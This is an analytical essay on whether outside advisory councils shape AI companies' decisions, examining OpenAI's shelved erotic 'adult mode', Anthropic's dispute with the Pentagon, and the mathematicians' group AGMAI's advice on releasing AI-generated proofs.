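Companies have good reasons to keep some advice private. Advisers are most useful before a design is final, as Axon's board found, and a company will not show unfinished products to people who might describe them to its rivals. Privacy also helps people to be frank. A psychologist might offer a hunch about how a 14-year-old would react to a message, and an engineer might admit that a safeguard often fails, if they don't expect their comments to appear in the news. Detailed advice about which cyber capabilities to restrict could also show attackers what a model can do.

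Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep council advice private, though they are less likely to say so publicly. If a council published a warning that OpenAI then ignored, the next family to sue would quote it. Keeping the warning confidential would only partly protect the company, because plaintiffs in American courts can demand internal documents. Companies might therefore prefer advisers to put less in writing, which would make the advice harder for company staff to use.

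The company usually decides which advice to reveal. OpenAI can tell the public that its advisers improved the tone of its messages to parents, but readers cannot find out whether the same advisers asked for a stronger safeguard and did not get it. A company can thus gain credibility from experts who privately disagree with it.

When a council publishes its advice, other experts can check it and point out what it missed, and anyone can see whether the company followed it. The Nonprofit Commission could not make OpenAI create the emergency fund the commission proposed, but readers can compare that proposal with the fund OpenAI created. If the commission had reported privately, readers would have had only OpenAI's statement that it was answering the commission's call.

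Public advice can also be more polite. The commissioners told OpenAI's board that they "trust the commitment to your mission runs deep" and headed their recommendations "What May Happen Now". A private memo could have been blunter and more specific, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI's other advisers are more candid in private.

Most of what is missing from the table does not need to be secret, though. A charter, a statement of pay and conflicts of interest, and a list of meeting dates would reveal nothing about an unreleased product. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 already requires US government advisory committees to file a charter and normally to give public notice of their meetings, even when the public cannot attend. These committees include the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon on secret matters. According to Anthropic, Richard Fontaine, who sits on its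 national security council, spent four years on that board.

Companies can also delay publication of the advice. Axon's members could discuss a product only after the company had made it public. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a related approach, in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes, and when the assessors can publish.

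OpenAI therefore accepts that outsiders with privileged access can still publish, at least for testing. Advice is more sensitive than test results because it often concerns plans that the company may abandon. But the mathematicians' group, which also deals with unreleased results, has promised to publish its advice to AI companies.

Delaying publication does not solve the problem of abandoned products, where Axon's members thought they might have had the most effect. A council could instead publish a yearly count of the proposals it discussed and how many the company later changed or dropped. The count would not prove that the advice caused the changes, but it would reveal little about any one product, and a long run of zeros would suggest that the council had little influence.

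## Has a council's advice changed what a company did?

Advice influences a company only if the company would have decided differently without it. A company that follows its council's recommendation may have planned to do the same thing anyway. Advice can also influence a company that rejects it, for example if advisers want to stop a product and the company responds by adding a safeguard.

Outsiders cannot see what a company would have done without its council, so they have to infer the council's influence from indirect evidence. Advice cannot have changed a decision that the company had already carried out. The company's stated reasons are some evidence of influence, particularly when they repeat an argument that only the council had made. Influence is less likely if pressure from other people would have been enough to change the decision. Outsiders can also compare similar decisions on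 which the council gave no known advice. Internal messages would be better evidence, but they rarely become public without a leak or a lawsuit.

Suppose that staff, investors and advisers all oppose a product, and the company drops it. If the investors' opposition alone would have stopped it, the advisers had no influence on that decision, however good their arguments. But if the investors objected because they had heard what the advisers thought, the advice influenced the decision indirectly. Both possibilities come up in the best-documented case from the newer councils, OpenAI's plan to allow erotic chat in ChatGPT.

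### OpenAI's "adult mode"

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. OpenAI had introduced its well-being council hours earlier. Altman had not warned his staff, and the post frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026.

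Critics of the plan included the businessman Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). He compared the policy to film ratings, which protect children but leave adults free to choose, and promised that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to people in a mental health crisis. The Journal reported that Altman also thought erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

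The plan to offer erotica was within the council's remit, and the members had met in person the week before. It is not publicly known whether anyone mentioned erotica at that meeting, but if Altman had not told his employees about the announcement, he probably had not asked the council either. The council's advice therefore very likely played no part in the decision.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the members on the plan's progress, and they objected unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in unhealthy ways, and that minors would get around any barrier. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Raines' lawsuit had used a similar phrase, accusing ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach", as Belanger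 noted.

The Decoder describes this as a unanimous vote, but the Journal described unanimous objections. A vote would suggest a more formal council, but in both accounts OpenAI heard no disagreement among its advisers. Axon's board, by contrast, had split eight to four when it voted against the Taser drone.

OpenAI told the members that it would go ahead despite their concerns, so their advice did not change the decision in January. The company also seems to have already decided when it asked for their views, which is closer to informing a council than to consulting it.

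### The delays

Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* gives the original launch date as December 2025, while its earlier *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives the start of 2026. If December is right, OpenAI had already missed its first date when the council met in January, so the members' objections at that meeting cannot have caused the first delay.

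In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again. It wanted to work on other products first, and said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. The council's objections might count as an internal concern, but so might objections from staff.

Later that month, the Journal reported on the council's meeting. OpenAI did not give up its plan for adult mode in response. In a statement to the Journal, quoted by Futurism, the company said it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the feature right. Futurism understood from the Journal that the launch might be about a month away, while The Decoder described the delay as indefinite.

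By then OpenAI planned to limit ChatGPT's erotica to text at launch, with no explicit images, audio or video. A company spokesperson called this smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget. The limit might be a concession to the council, but nobody has reported that, and text is also the easiest format to control.

Then, on 25 or 26 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, which OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper. Business Today (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the plan was "on hold" and reported that people inside the company had already debated scrapping it.

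### Other reasons for shelving it

OpenAI had many reasons to stop besides its council's advice. The most concrete was that its age-estimation software at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have misclassified about 12 million of them. Fewer would have had erotic chats, since they would also have had to seek them out. Code in the ChatGPT app suggested that OpenAI also planned an age verification step, which might have stopped some. But even if only 1% of the 12 million had erotic chats, that would be 120,000 minors a week.

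The age check gave OpenAI a reason to wait, whatever its managers thought of erotica. Even a manager who saw nothing wrong with erotic chat for adults would not want to offer it to children by accident, especially while the company faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death and an FTC inquiry.

OpenAI also reportedly found it hard to train its models to produce erotic content after previously training them to avoid it. The company needed models that would write a sex scene between consenting adults but reliably refuse one involving children or a lack of consent, which is much harder than refusing all sexual requests.

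Employees worried that people would use the feature compulsively, ask for increasingly extreme content and neglect their real relationships. Some questioned whether it fitted OpenAI's mission. The head of product policy, who was responsible for the rules on ChatGPT's behaviour, lost her job soon after raising concerns about the plan, according to the Journal report cited by TechRadar. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited an allegation that she strongly denied. She had more day-to-day authority over ChatGPT than any council member, and OpenAI continued with the plan even though she had also objected.

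Investors thought the feature offered too little reward for its risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Their view probably mattered, because the main commercial argument for erotica was that it would bring in users and money. If investors did not believe that, OpenAI had much less reason to accept the risks.

OpenAI was also dropping side projects to concentrate on productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) set the decision in the context of that effort and of growing concern about the risks to society and to the company's reputation. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI closed its video generator Sora the same week, and that a planned $1 billion investment from Disney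 fell through.

### Did the council matter?

The well-being council was supposed to advise on Sora as well as ChatGPT, but there is no report that its members wanted OpenAI to close the Sora app. OpenAI closed it anyway to concentrate on its main products, although people were already using it. A company willing to do that would not have needed much persuading to drop an unfinished feature that its investors disliked and that might reach children.

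Reports of the Financial Times story also differ on whether the council played any part in ending the plan. The Next Web lists advisers among those whose resistance ended it. Sriram's summary for Reuters and Engadget's article mention only employees and investors. The Decoder mentions the council's objections as background. Later articles may have combined the Financial Times story with the Journal's reporting from earlier that month, which would make the council look more important to the final decision than either newspaper had shown.

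The best evidence of the council's influence is that OpenAI reportedly shelved the plan partly to wait for long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. That reason matches the council's first objection, about dependence, and none of the technical problems, such as the age check. But the argument may not have come from the council. Employees had raised similar concerns, and OpenAI had admitted in August 2025, before the council existed, that one of its models sometimes failed to recognise emotional dependency.

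The advice could also have influenced OpenAI because it leaked. In January, OpenAI could disregard the council with little risk because hardly anyone knew what its members had said. After the Journal's report, anyone could know that the company's own experts had opposed the plan unanimously and predicted deaths. If OpenAI had launched adult mode and a user had come to harm, a lawyer could have quoted the "sexy suicide coach" warning in court. Already doubtful investors would have had another reason to worry. Something similar happened at Axon, where the board's private vote did not stop the Taser drone announcement but its members' public resignations helped pause the project.

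The timing fits all of these explanations equally well. OpenAI told the council in January that it would go ahead, then stopped within weeks of the leak, but the change of product strategy, Sora's closure and the investors' doubts also became public at around the same time. Nobody has said publicly who gave the Journal its account of the meeting. If it was a council member, breaking confidence was more likely to change the outcome than the advice itself was. If it was an employee, the council's main contribution was to give staff something to quote.

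The council probably did not change whether OpenAI launched adult mode that spring. The age check, the training problems and the investors seem enough to explain the delay. The council may have lengthened it, or made it easier for OpenAI to say the feature was on hold than to promise it for the next month. OpenAI's later decisions about the feature would provide better evidence. If OpenAI fixes its age check and still holds the feature back because of emotional dependence, the council's argument will look more important than it does now. If OpenAI launches as soon as the technical problems are solved, the members' main objection will have made little difference.

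OpenAI has not revived the plan so far. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that the adult-content feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's old restrictions on erotic content still applied. News searches from October onwards found no change.

### Parental controls

OpenAI reports a smaller case of influence. In 2025, individual experts who later joined the council advised it on parental controls, helping it choose which controls to build first and shaping the tone of its alerts to parents.

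The controls came out in September 2025. They included Quiet Hours, which lets parents block access to ChatGPT at set times (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). OpenAI has not said which controls the experts put first or what order its own staff had in mind, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed the order or only confirmed it.

The claim about the alerts is easier to believe. The experts gave their views before OpenAI released the feature, so their advice could have shaped it. The Raines' lawsuit asked the court to require alerts to parents, which might explain why OpenAI wanted them, but not why the message sounds the way it does. A psychologist who has worked with frightened parents is likely to improve a message written by a product team. OpenAI had an interest in making its new council look good, but its claim is modest, and any of the experts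 could have contradicted it.

The evidence of influence is better for the alerts than for adult mode, even though adult mode was by far the more important decision. This is partly because rewriting the alerts took little work and nobody at the company stood to lose by it. Adult mode, however, was something the chief executive had publicly promised and expected to bring in money. Advisers can expect to win most arguments in which the company has no strong reason to disagree, so such wins are weak evidence of how it would treat advice it did not like.

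The example also does little to show that a council is worth having, since OpenAI got this advice before it had formed one.

OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. This version has tighter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders and sex, and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. OpenAI also extended its alerts to parents to cover eating disorders, but the alerts contain only limited information and parents still cannot read the conversations.

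The rule about feelings would address the kind of dependence the council warned about in January. But OpenAI had many other reasons to adopt it, including lawsuits over teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots. Elgan asks why, if the company knows how to make ChatGPT safer in these ways, it does so only for teenagers. OpenAI would presumably answer, as it did about erotica, that it should treat adults like adults. The council's warning also covered adults, and OpenAI has been slower to agree with that part.

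### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's national security council was about six months old when the company fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its Claude models.

Anthropic's usage policy forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to replace the company's restrictions with general permission for "all lawful use". According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in San Francisco on 9 March, the company accepted most of this but insisted on keeping those two limits. The Pentagon gave it until 5:01 pm on 27 February to drop them.

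Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon said it had formally designated Anthropic and its products a supply chain risk, "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, had ended the contract that made Claude available to all three branches.

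The courts have split over the case. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's ban. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important military operation to fail. Anthropic maintains that AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.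 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The council was unusually well qualified to advise on a dispute like this. Its members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary who knew how the Pentagon buys things, and Christopher Fonzone. Fonzone had led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what is legal, and had earlier been special counsel to the Pentagon's top lawyer. He was an obvious person for Anthropic's leaders to ask how much surveillance the government might consider "lawful".

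It is not publicly known whether they asked. No news or court material found describes the council, or any member acting for it, taking part in the dispute. Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. The court released their emails, and *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two argued about limits on Claude's use, not access to it. If the emails don't mention the council, that would mean little, because chief executives don't normally tell the other side which advisers they have consulted.

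Anthropic told the court that its policy had always prohibited the two disputed uses, so the council, formed in August 2025, cannot have been the source of those limits. Anthropic also kept the limits, so there is no change to attribute to the council. Its members could have strengthened Amodei's resolve or urged him to compromise, and the outcome would look the same either way.

If the council had any influence, it may have been on which restrictions Anthropic gave up. The company said it had worked with the Pentagon on changes to its restrictions and was defending only two by the end. Council members who had run military and intelligence programmes could have helped decide which limits mattered most, but so could Anthropic's own lawyers and policy staff, and there is no evidence about who did.

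The council's announced job of finding applications and partners would not have required Anthropic to consult it about the dispute. The council was also supposed to support what Anthropic called "industry-leading standards" for responsible national security work, which was the part of its job closest to the dispute. A company could read that as covering autonomous weapons, but it could just as easily treat its usage policy as a matter for executives.

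Other people with similar careers publicly supported Anthropic. On 5 March a group of leaders from national security, business and technology wrote to four senior members of Congress expressing concern about the designation, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). In April former senior national security officials filed a brief in the Washington appeal, arguing that the designation was a pretext for punishing the company. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) names eight of its own members and officers who signed. None of the eight is on Anthropic's council, though a council member may also have signed.

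Council members would have had good reasons to stay quiet. A judge would give less weight to a brief from the company's own advisers than to one from former officials with no connection to it. The dispute could also have made some members' other positions awkward. When Shanahan joined the council, he sat on the board of Leidos, a defence contractor, and Hegseth's order threatened contractors that did business with Anthropic. Members' government connections, which were useful for winning government work, may also have made it harder for them to defend the company against the government.

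In August 2026 Anthropic put an executive, the former trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in charge of its relations with the US government. Constantin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026) describes the relationship as deeply strained. The council had not prevented the breakdown, but that is evidence about its influence on the government rather than on Anthropic. The public evidence is about equally consistent with the council having had a large influence on Anthropic and with it having had none.

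## What changed when the mathematicians OpenAI approached formed their own group?

The mathematicians OpenAI approached in September 2026 left better evidence of their influence than Anthropic's national security council did. On 29 September they published their advice about a release, which OpenAI carried out a week later.

### How the group began

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten AI-generated results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). Early that month, some leading mathematicians met at the company's San Francisco offices to discuss what humans would do if AI surpassed them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The mathematician Daniel Litt saw a chance of a world with "no high-quality mathematics research".

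On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. A dispute over credit overshadowed the news, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI employees told him that the model had not looked up user data, but they did not answer the question about training. Buckmaster accused nobody, and OpenAI maintains that its researchers and AI agents did not see the pair's work in advance.

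Mathematicians protested in a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 had endorsed by 22 September, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). It is probably the declaration of 11 September that The Harvard Crimson mentions in *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). In that declaration, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that using famous open problems to test AI damages the subject.

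OpenAI responded by approaching some mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed their own group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and announced it on 21 September. The same day, OpenAI explained that it wanted advice because it had to decide how to tell the field about a new model's results. The model, which it had begun training on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians.

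Accounts of the group's origin differ slightly. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard professor and member, told the Crimson that the mathematicians had declined OpenAI's offer and organised independently. AGMAI writes on its website that they decided "in agreement with OpenAI" to create an independent group instead. The group's post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), omits the word "instead", so its readers could easily take AGMAI for the board OpenAI had wanted. Martin Hairer, another member, complained of a "torrent of misinformation" and pointed out that OpenAI had not contacted all nine members.

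These accounts are compatible if OpenAI proposed a board of its own, the mathematicians refused, and the company accepted the group they formed instead. None of the accounts names the people OpenAI first approached, which matters because those people invited the other members.

### What independence changed

AGMAI's members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Wood. OpenAI did not appoint them and cannot remove them, whereas Google could have dropped any member of ATEAC. Mathematicians did not elect them either, and Hairer admits that the nine are not a representative sample. All of them work in Europe or the United States.

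The group's members are unpaid, as Meta's four advisers were, but the group differs in who supports its work. The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton where De Lellis and Witten work, hosts it and helps with computing, legal matters and communications. Axon, by contrast, helped pay for the staff of its own ethics board.

AGMAI promised to publish its recommendations on its own website rather than let a company choose what to reveal. Hairer wrote that members had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public or whom they could consult, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". That exception could cover a lot, such as unpublished proofs or OpenAI's release plans, so the public may not see everything members told the company.

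The group also offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Wood said the members "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI". A company's own council cannot easily advise that company's rivals, who would have little reason to trust it.

Independence did not give the group any power. AGMAI has no vote in any company's decisions, and OpenAI did not agree to consult it or respond to it. The same is true of the well-being council. AGMAI might learn less than the council does, because a company may show more to advisers it has chosen. When AGMAI first asked mathematicians for their views, OpenAI had announced that many results existed but had given no details.

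Independence did not broaden the group's subject either. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the development of their models. When the Crimson asked Wood about wider limits on the industry, she declined to comment because she was "not expert enough" on AI systems in general.

### The argument over joining

Hairer, who teaches at EPFL in Lausanne and at Imperial College London, defended his decision the day after the announcement. He agreed with critics that AI companies could ignore the group, that they would try to "spin" whatever it said with far more publicity than the members could generate, and that any advice would upset a large part of the profession.

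Hairer gave four reasons for joining anyway. Companies had been releasing important results on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship", and mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain. AI was already raising questions about credit and understanding that would not go away if mathematicians refused to talk to the labs. Turning OpenAI down would have let it portray them as "out of touch luddites". The protest statement had also called on companies to address these problems, and he thought it would be hypocritical to back out at the first chance to help.

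OpenAI also benefited from the publicity of being able to announce that eminent mathematicians were advising it, even if it went on to ignore them. Hairer's other reasons support talking to the company but give little reason to expect it to listen.

In a comment under Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi argued that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards "if they had been interested in the slightest", and suggested that mathematicians put their energy into organising themselves. A commenter on the blog of Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thought that even a boycott by every academic would cost OpenAI and Anthropic relatively little. Another replied that mathematicians did have leverage, because businesses would not buy AI from companies that might use it to compete with them.

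Buzzi's objection is strongest for problems such as poor citation, because the companies must already have known to cite earlier work. But mathematicians had no agreed rules for a proof that nobody understood, as Wood said, so even a well-meaning company could have used advice on that question.

### What AGMAI recommended

AGMAI received more than 600 replies to its request for views, and on 29 September, eight days after its launch, it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. A "clear plurality" of respondents, though not necessarily a majority, supported the recommendations.

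AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and it also advised companies that would carry on regardless. It said that a mathematician who fully understands a result should post the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. A proof that even the people who prompted the AI do not understand is a harder case, because mathematicians expect authors to understand their arguments, check them and take responsibility for them. Where no author can, AGMAI wanted the company to take several steps to compensate.

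The company should search the literature and credit earlier ideas, even if its model found them independently. It should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction. It should deposit the results in a repository that no AI company controls, and publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. As far as possible, the proofs should be in a form that a computer can check. If the company releases many results together, it should report how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

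AGMAI asked companies to pay for the work of understanding the results too, but wanted existing nonprofits to decide how to spend the money. In *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) adds that the group called for fair access to AI models, to avoid dividing science into a hierarchy.

The request for prompts and methods was the most contested in principle. Woit had made a similar request the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, in *A Modest Proposal* (2026), arguing that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe their methods as experimental scientists do. One commenter objected that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks a human author to reproduce a moment of inspiration. Woit replied that mathematicians need to know how people use the new tools in order to decide how to deal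 with them. AGMAI's case rests partly on a different argument, that a human author can answer questions about a proof at a seminar, and that records of the model's work are a partial substitute when there is no such person.

Some mathematicians liked the recommendations. Capucci (2026) was pleased that AGMAI had first invited the companies "to *not do it*", and Woit thought the group had made several excellent points.

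### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub containing 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. A single AI agent produced almost all of these from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its recommendations.

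The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI did in October and November.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders cannot use | Continued | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Posted 722 manuscripts a week after the advice | Apparently, though it may hold others |
| Credit earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases | Not fully |
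| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking for alternatives | No |
| Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing use, without naming the model | Partly |
| Provide proofs a computer can check | Provided them for many of the results | Largely |
| Report failed attempts and how it chose the problems | Published statistics on attempted problems | At least partly |
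| Fund human understanding through existing nonprofits | Pledged $5 million to an effort with the Simons Foundation | Largely |
| Let mathematicians lead the work of understanding | Asked outside experts to organise groups | Cannot be judged yet |
| Avoid using results as marketing | Announced them on its own site as the work of a new model | Cannot be judged |

OpenAI openly rejected the first recommendation, but did not mention that AGMAI had made it. The company wrote that it was "important to continue to evaluate" its internal models on mathematics and other sciences, so that it could develop better tools for those fields. This is reasonable from OpenAI's point of view, since a company needs hard problems to find out what its model can do. But it does not answer the objection that much of the burden falls on mathematicians, who have to make sense of the results.

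The repository was a smaller request, and OpenAI could still have met it later. The repository included rules for revising and citing papers, as AGMAI had wanted, but OpenAI kept control. By the middle of the month OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, leaving 719, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

It is harder to say whether OpenAI treated the results as marketing. AGMAI had asked companies to explain how they obtained their results. OpenAI's statement that one prompt was usually enough helps with that, but it also advertises the model very well. Dent (2026) made the single prompt the main point of the summary of *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

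### How much of this was AGMAI's doing?

Before AGMAI existed, OpenAI was already doing some of what the group would recommend. Its August release included computer-checked proofs in the programming language Lean. It also included a file called formalization.yaml, which lists the exact statements the computer had checked, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. AGMAI later recommended such a file. OpenAI had also published walkthroughs of the model's reasoning and a rough cost of less than $2,000 per problem.

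The October release arguably did a worse job of explaining the model's reasoning than the August one. In August, OpenAI published walkthroughs for ten results. In October, it published ten summaries for 372 results, fewer than 3% of them. It gave the average computing use as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its strongest subscription service, but outsiders would find it easier to judge the cost from a dollar figure.

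When OpenAI released its ten results in August, Willison (2026) remarked in *1st August 2026* that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent money on without success. In October, OpenAI published statistics for the first time on how many problems the model had attempted.

The best evidence that AGMAI influenced OpenAI is that OpenAI included a count of attempts a week after AGMAI asked for one. OpenAI had left the count out two months earlier, in August, and had a reason to do so again, because a count makes a model look less impressive. But others had also wanted more openness, and OpenAI's own staff may have suggested including the count. With hundreds of results, journalists would have asked how many problems the model had tried even if AGMAI hadn't.

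The timing also limits how much AGMAI's published advice could have changed. OpenAI had only a week to apply it to 722 manuscripts, which is enough time to add statistics but perhaps not to rewrite papers properly. The group may have given some of its advice privately before 29 September. OpenAI could have delayed the release, but AGMAI had also told companies to publish as soon as possible, so OpenAI could not easily follow all of the group's advice.

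### Money and access

On 6 October OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. Nine days later the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation will jointly commit the $15 million in funding and resources, including $5 million pledged by OpenAI.

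A foundation with long experience of giving grants is the sort of institution AGMAI had in mind. It is less clear how much the companies will influence which projects get money. We also can't tell from the timing who deserves credit for the idea. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to the wider protest. The pledge came 16 days after AGMAI published its advice, and three organisations would not usually agree on $15 million that quickly, so they could have started earlier, with or without the group's encouragement.

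AGMAI had wanted support to depend on how important and complex the results were. OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $13,400 for each of the 372 results, and the programme may have to cover later ones too. Woit cites an estimate that OpenAI used resources worth more than $10 million on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. It seems checking and explaining a proof will have a much smaller budget than finding one, at least for the famous problems.

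In November, OpenAI also expanded a programme that gives researchers free use of ChatGPT. It will now reach up to 200,000 people, according to *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. But the programme began in July, before the protest, and the new grants are for ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary subscription. AGMAI's complaint was about unreleased models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI wrote in October that it was working to release the model behind the results, which would do more to meet that complaint than free subscriptions to a weaker model.

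### A different approach three weeks later

On 26 October, almost four weeks after AGMAI published its advice, OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. There was one each in mathematics, computer science and physics.

This time OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" instead of simply posting the papers. The shepherds would organise groups to understand the new results and advise on how to release them. The experts recommended three different release strategies, which suggests that they had some say. OpenAI credited feedback from "the associated academic communities" for the change.

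This comes closer to AGMAI's principle that a company should make sure human understanding follows a result. It fits less well with another AGMAI principle, that companies should not direct this work even when they produced the results. OpenAI chose the shepherds, whereas AGMAI's members had insisted on choosing themselves. The difference may not matter much if the shepherds can invite anyone, publish criticism and decline OpenAI's suggestions. If they cannot, OpenAI will have created something like the advisory board the mathematicians turned down in September, but with a separate group for each result.

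OpenAI also described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This is more candid than presenting them as finished papers, and it signals that readers shouldn't expect a polished argument. But a company could use the label as an excuse for not doing work that AGMAI thinks it should do itself. The group had anticipated that models might not meet a mathematician's standards of attribution and explanation, and wrote that companies were still responsible for doing the best they could.

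## Are the councils designed to influence decisions or to manage stakeholders?

The mathematicians OpenAI approached cared about the terms of their role. They were willing to advise the company, but not on a board of its own. Such terms are some of the best evidence of what a company wants from a council, because the company chooses them before it knows whether it will like the advice. Outsiders can also sometimes see the terms, though they seldom see the advice.

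A company that wants its council to influence decisions should promise to consult it before making certain ones, show members plans that are still secret, and let them raise subjects of their own. It should also respond to their advice, let them publish it, at least eventually, and give up the power to drop them for advice it dislikes. A company that only wants to manage stakeholders needs well-known members and a public launch. Those commitments would slow it down and expose it to criticism.

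Either prediction could be wrong. A busy team may want advice but never write rules for its council. A company may also grant strong terms to impress people, since a promise to answer every recommendation reassures a regulator more than a list of professors does. But strong terms constrain a company whatever its reasons for granting them.

### Ethics washing and decoupling

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) wrote that ethics washing by technology companies was on the rise, but also warned against "ethics bashing", or trivialising ethics and moral philosophy. Bietti argued that moral philosophy can help people compare different kinds of regulation and does not oblige anyone to let companies regulate themselves. Critics who dismiss a council's advice only because a company asked for it risk a mistake similar to ethics bashing.

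Definitions of ethics washing differ over whether motive matters. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes it as a strategy in which companies adopt the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, describes it as a gap between a company's principles and its regular practice, which can also arise when employees have unclear roles or conflicting incentives. Judging OpenAI's well-being council by the first definition requires knowing why the company announced it, and the public has a little evidence about that. The second definition depends on whether product teams routinely take questions to the council, for which there is almost no public evidence.

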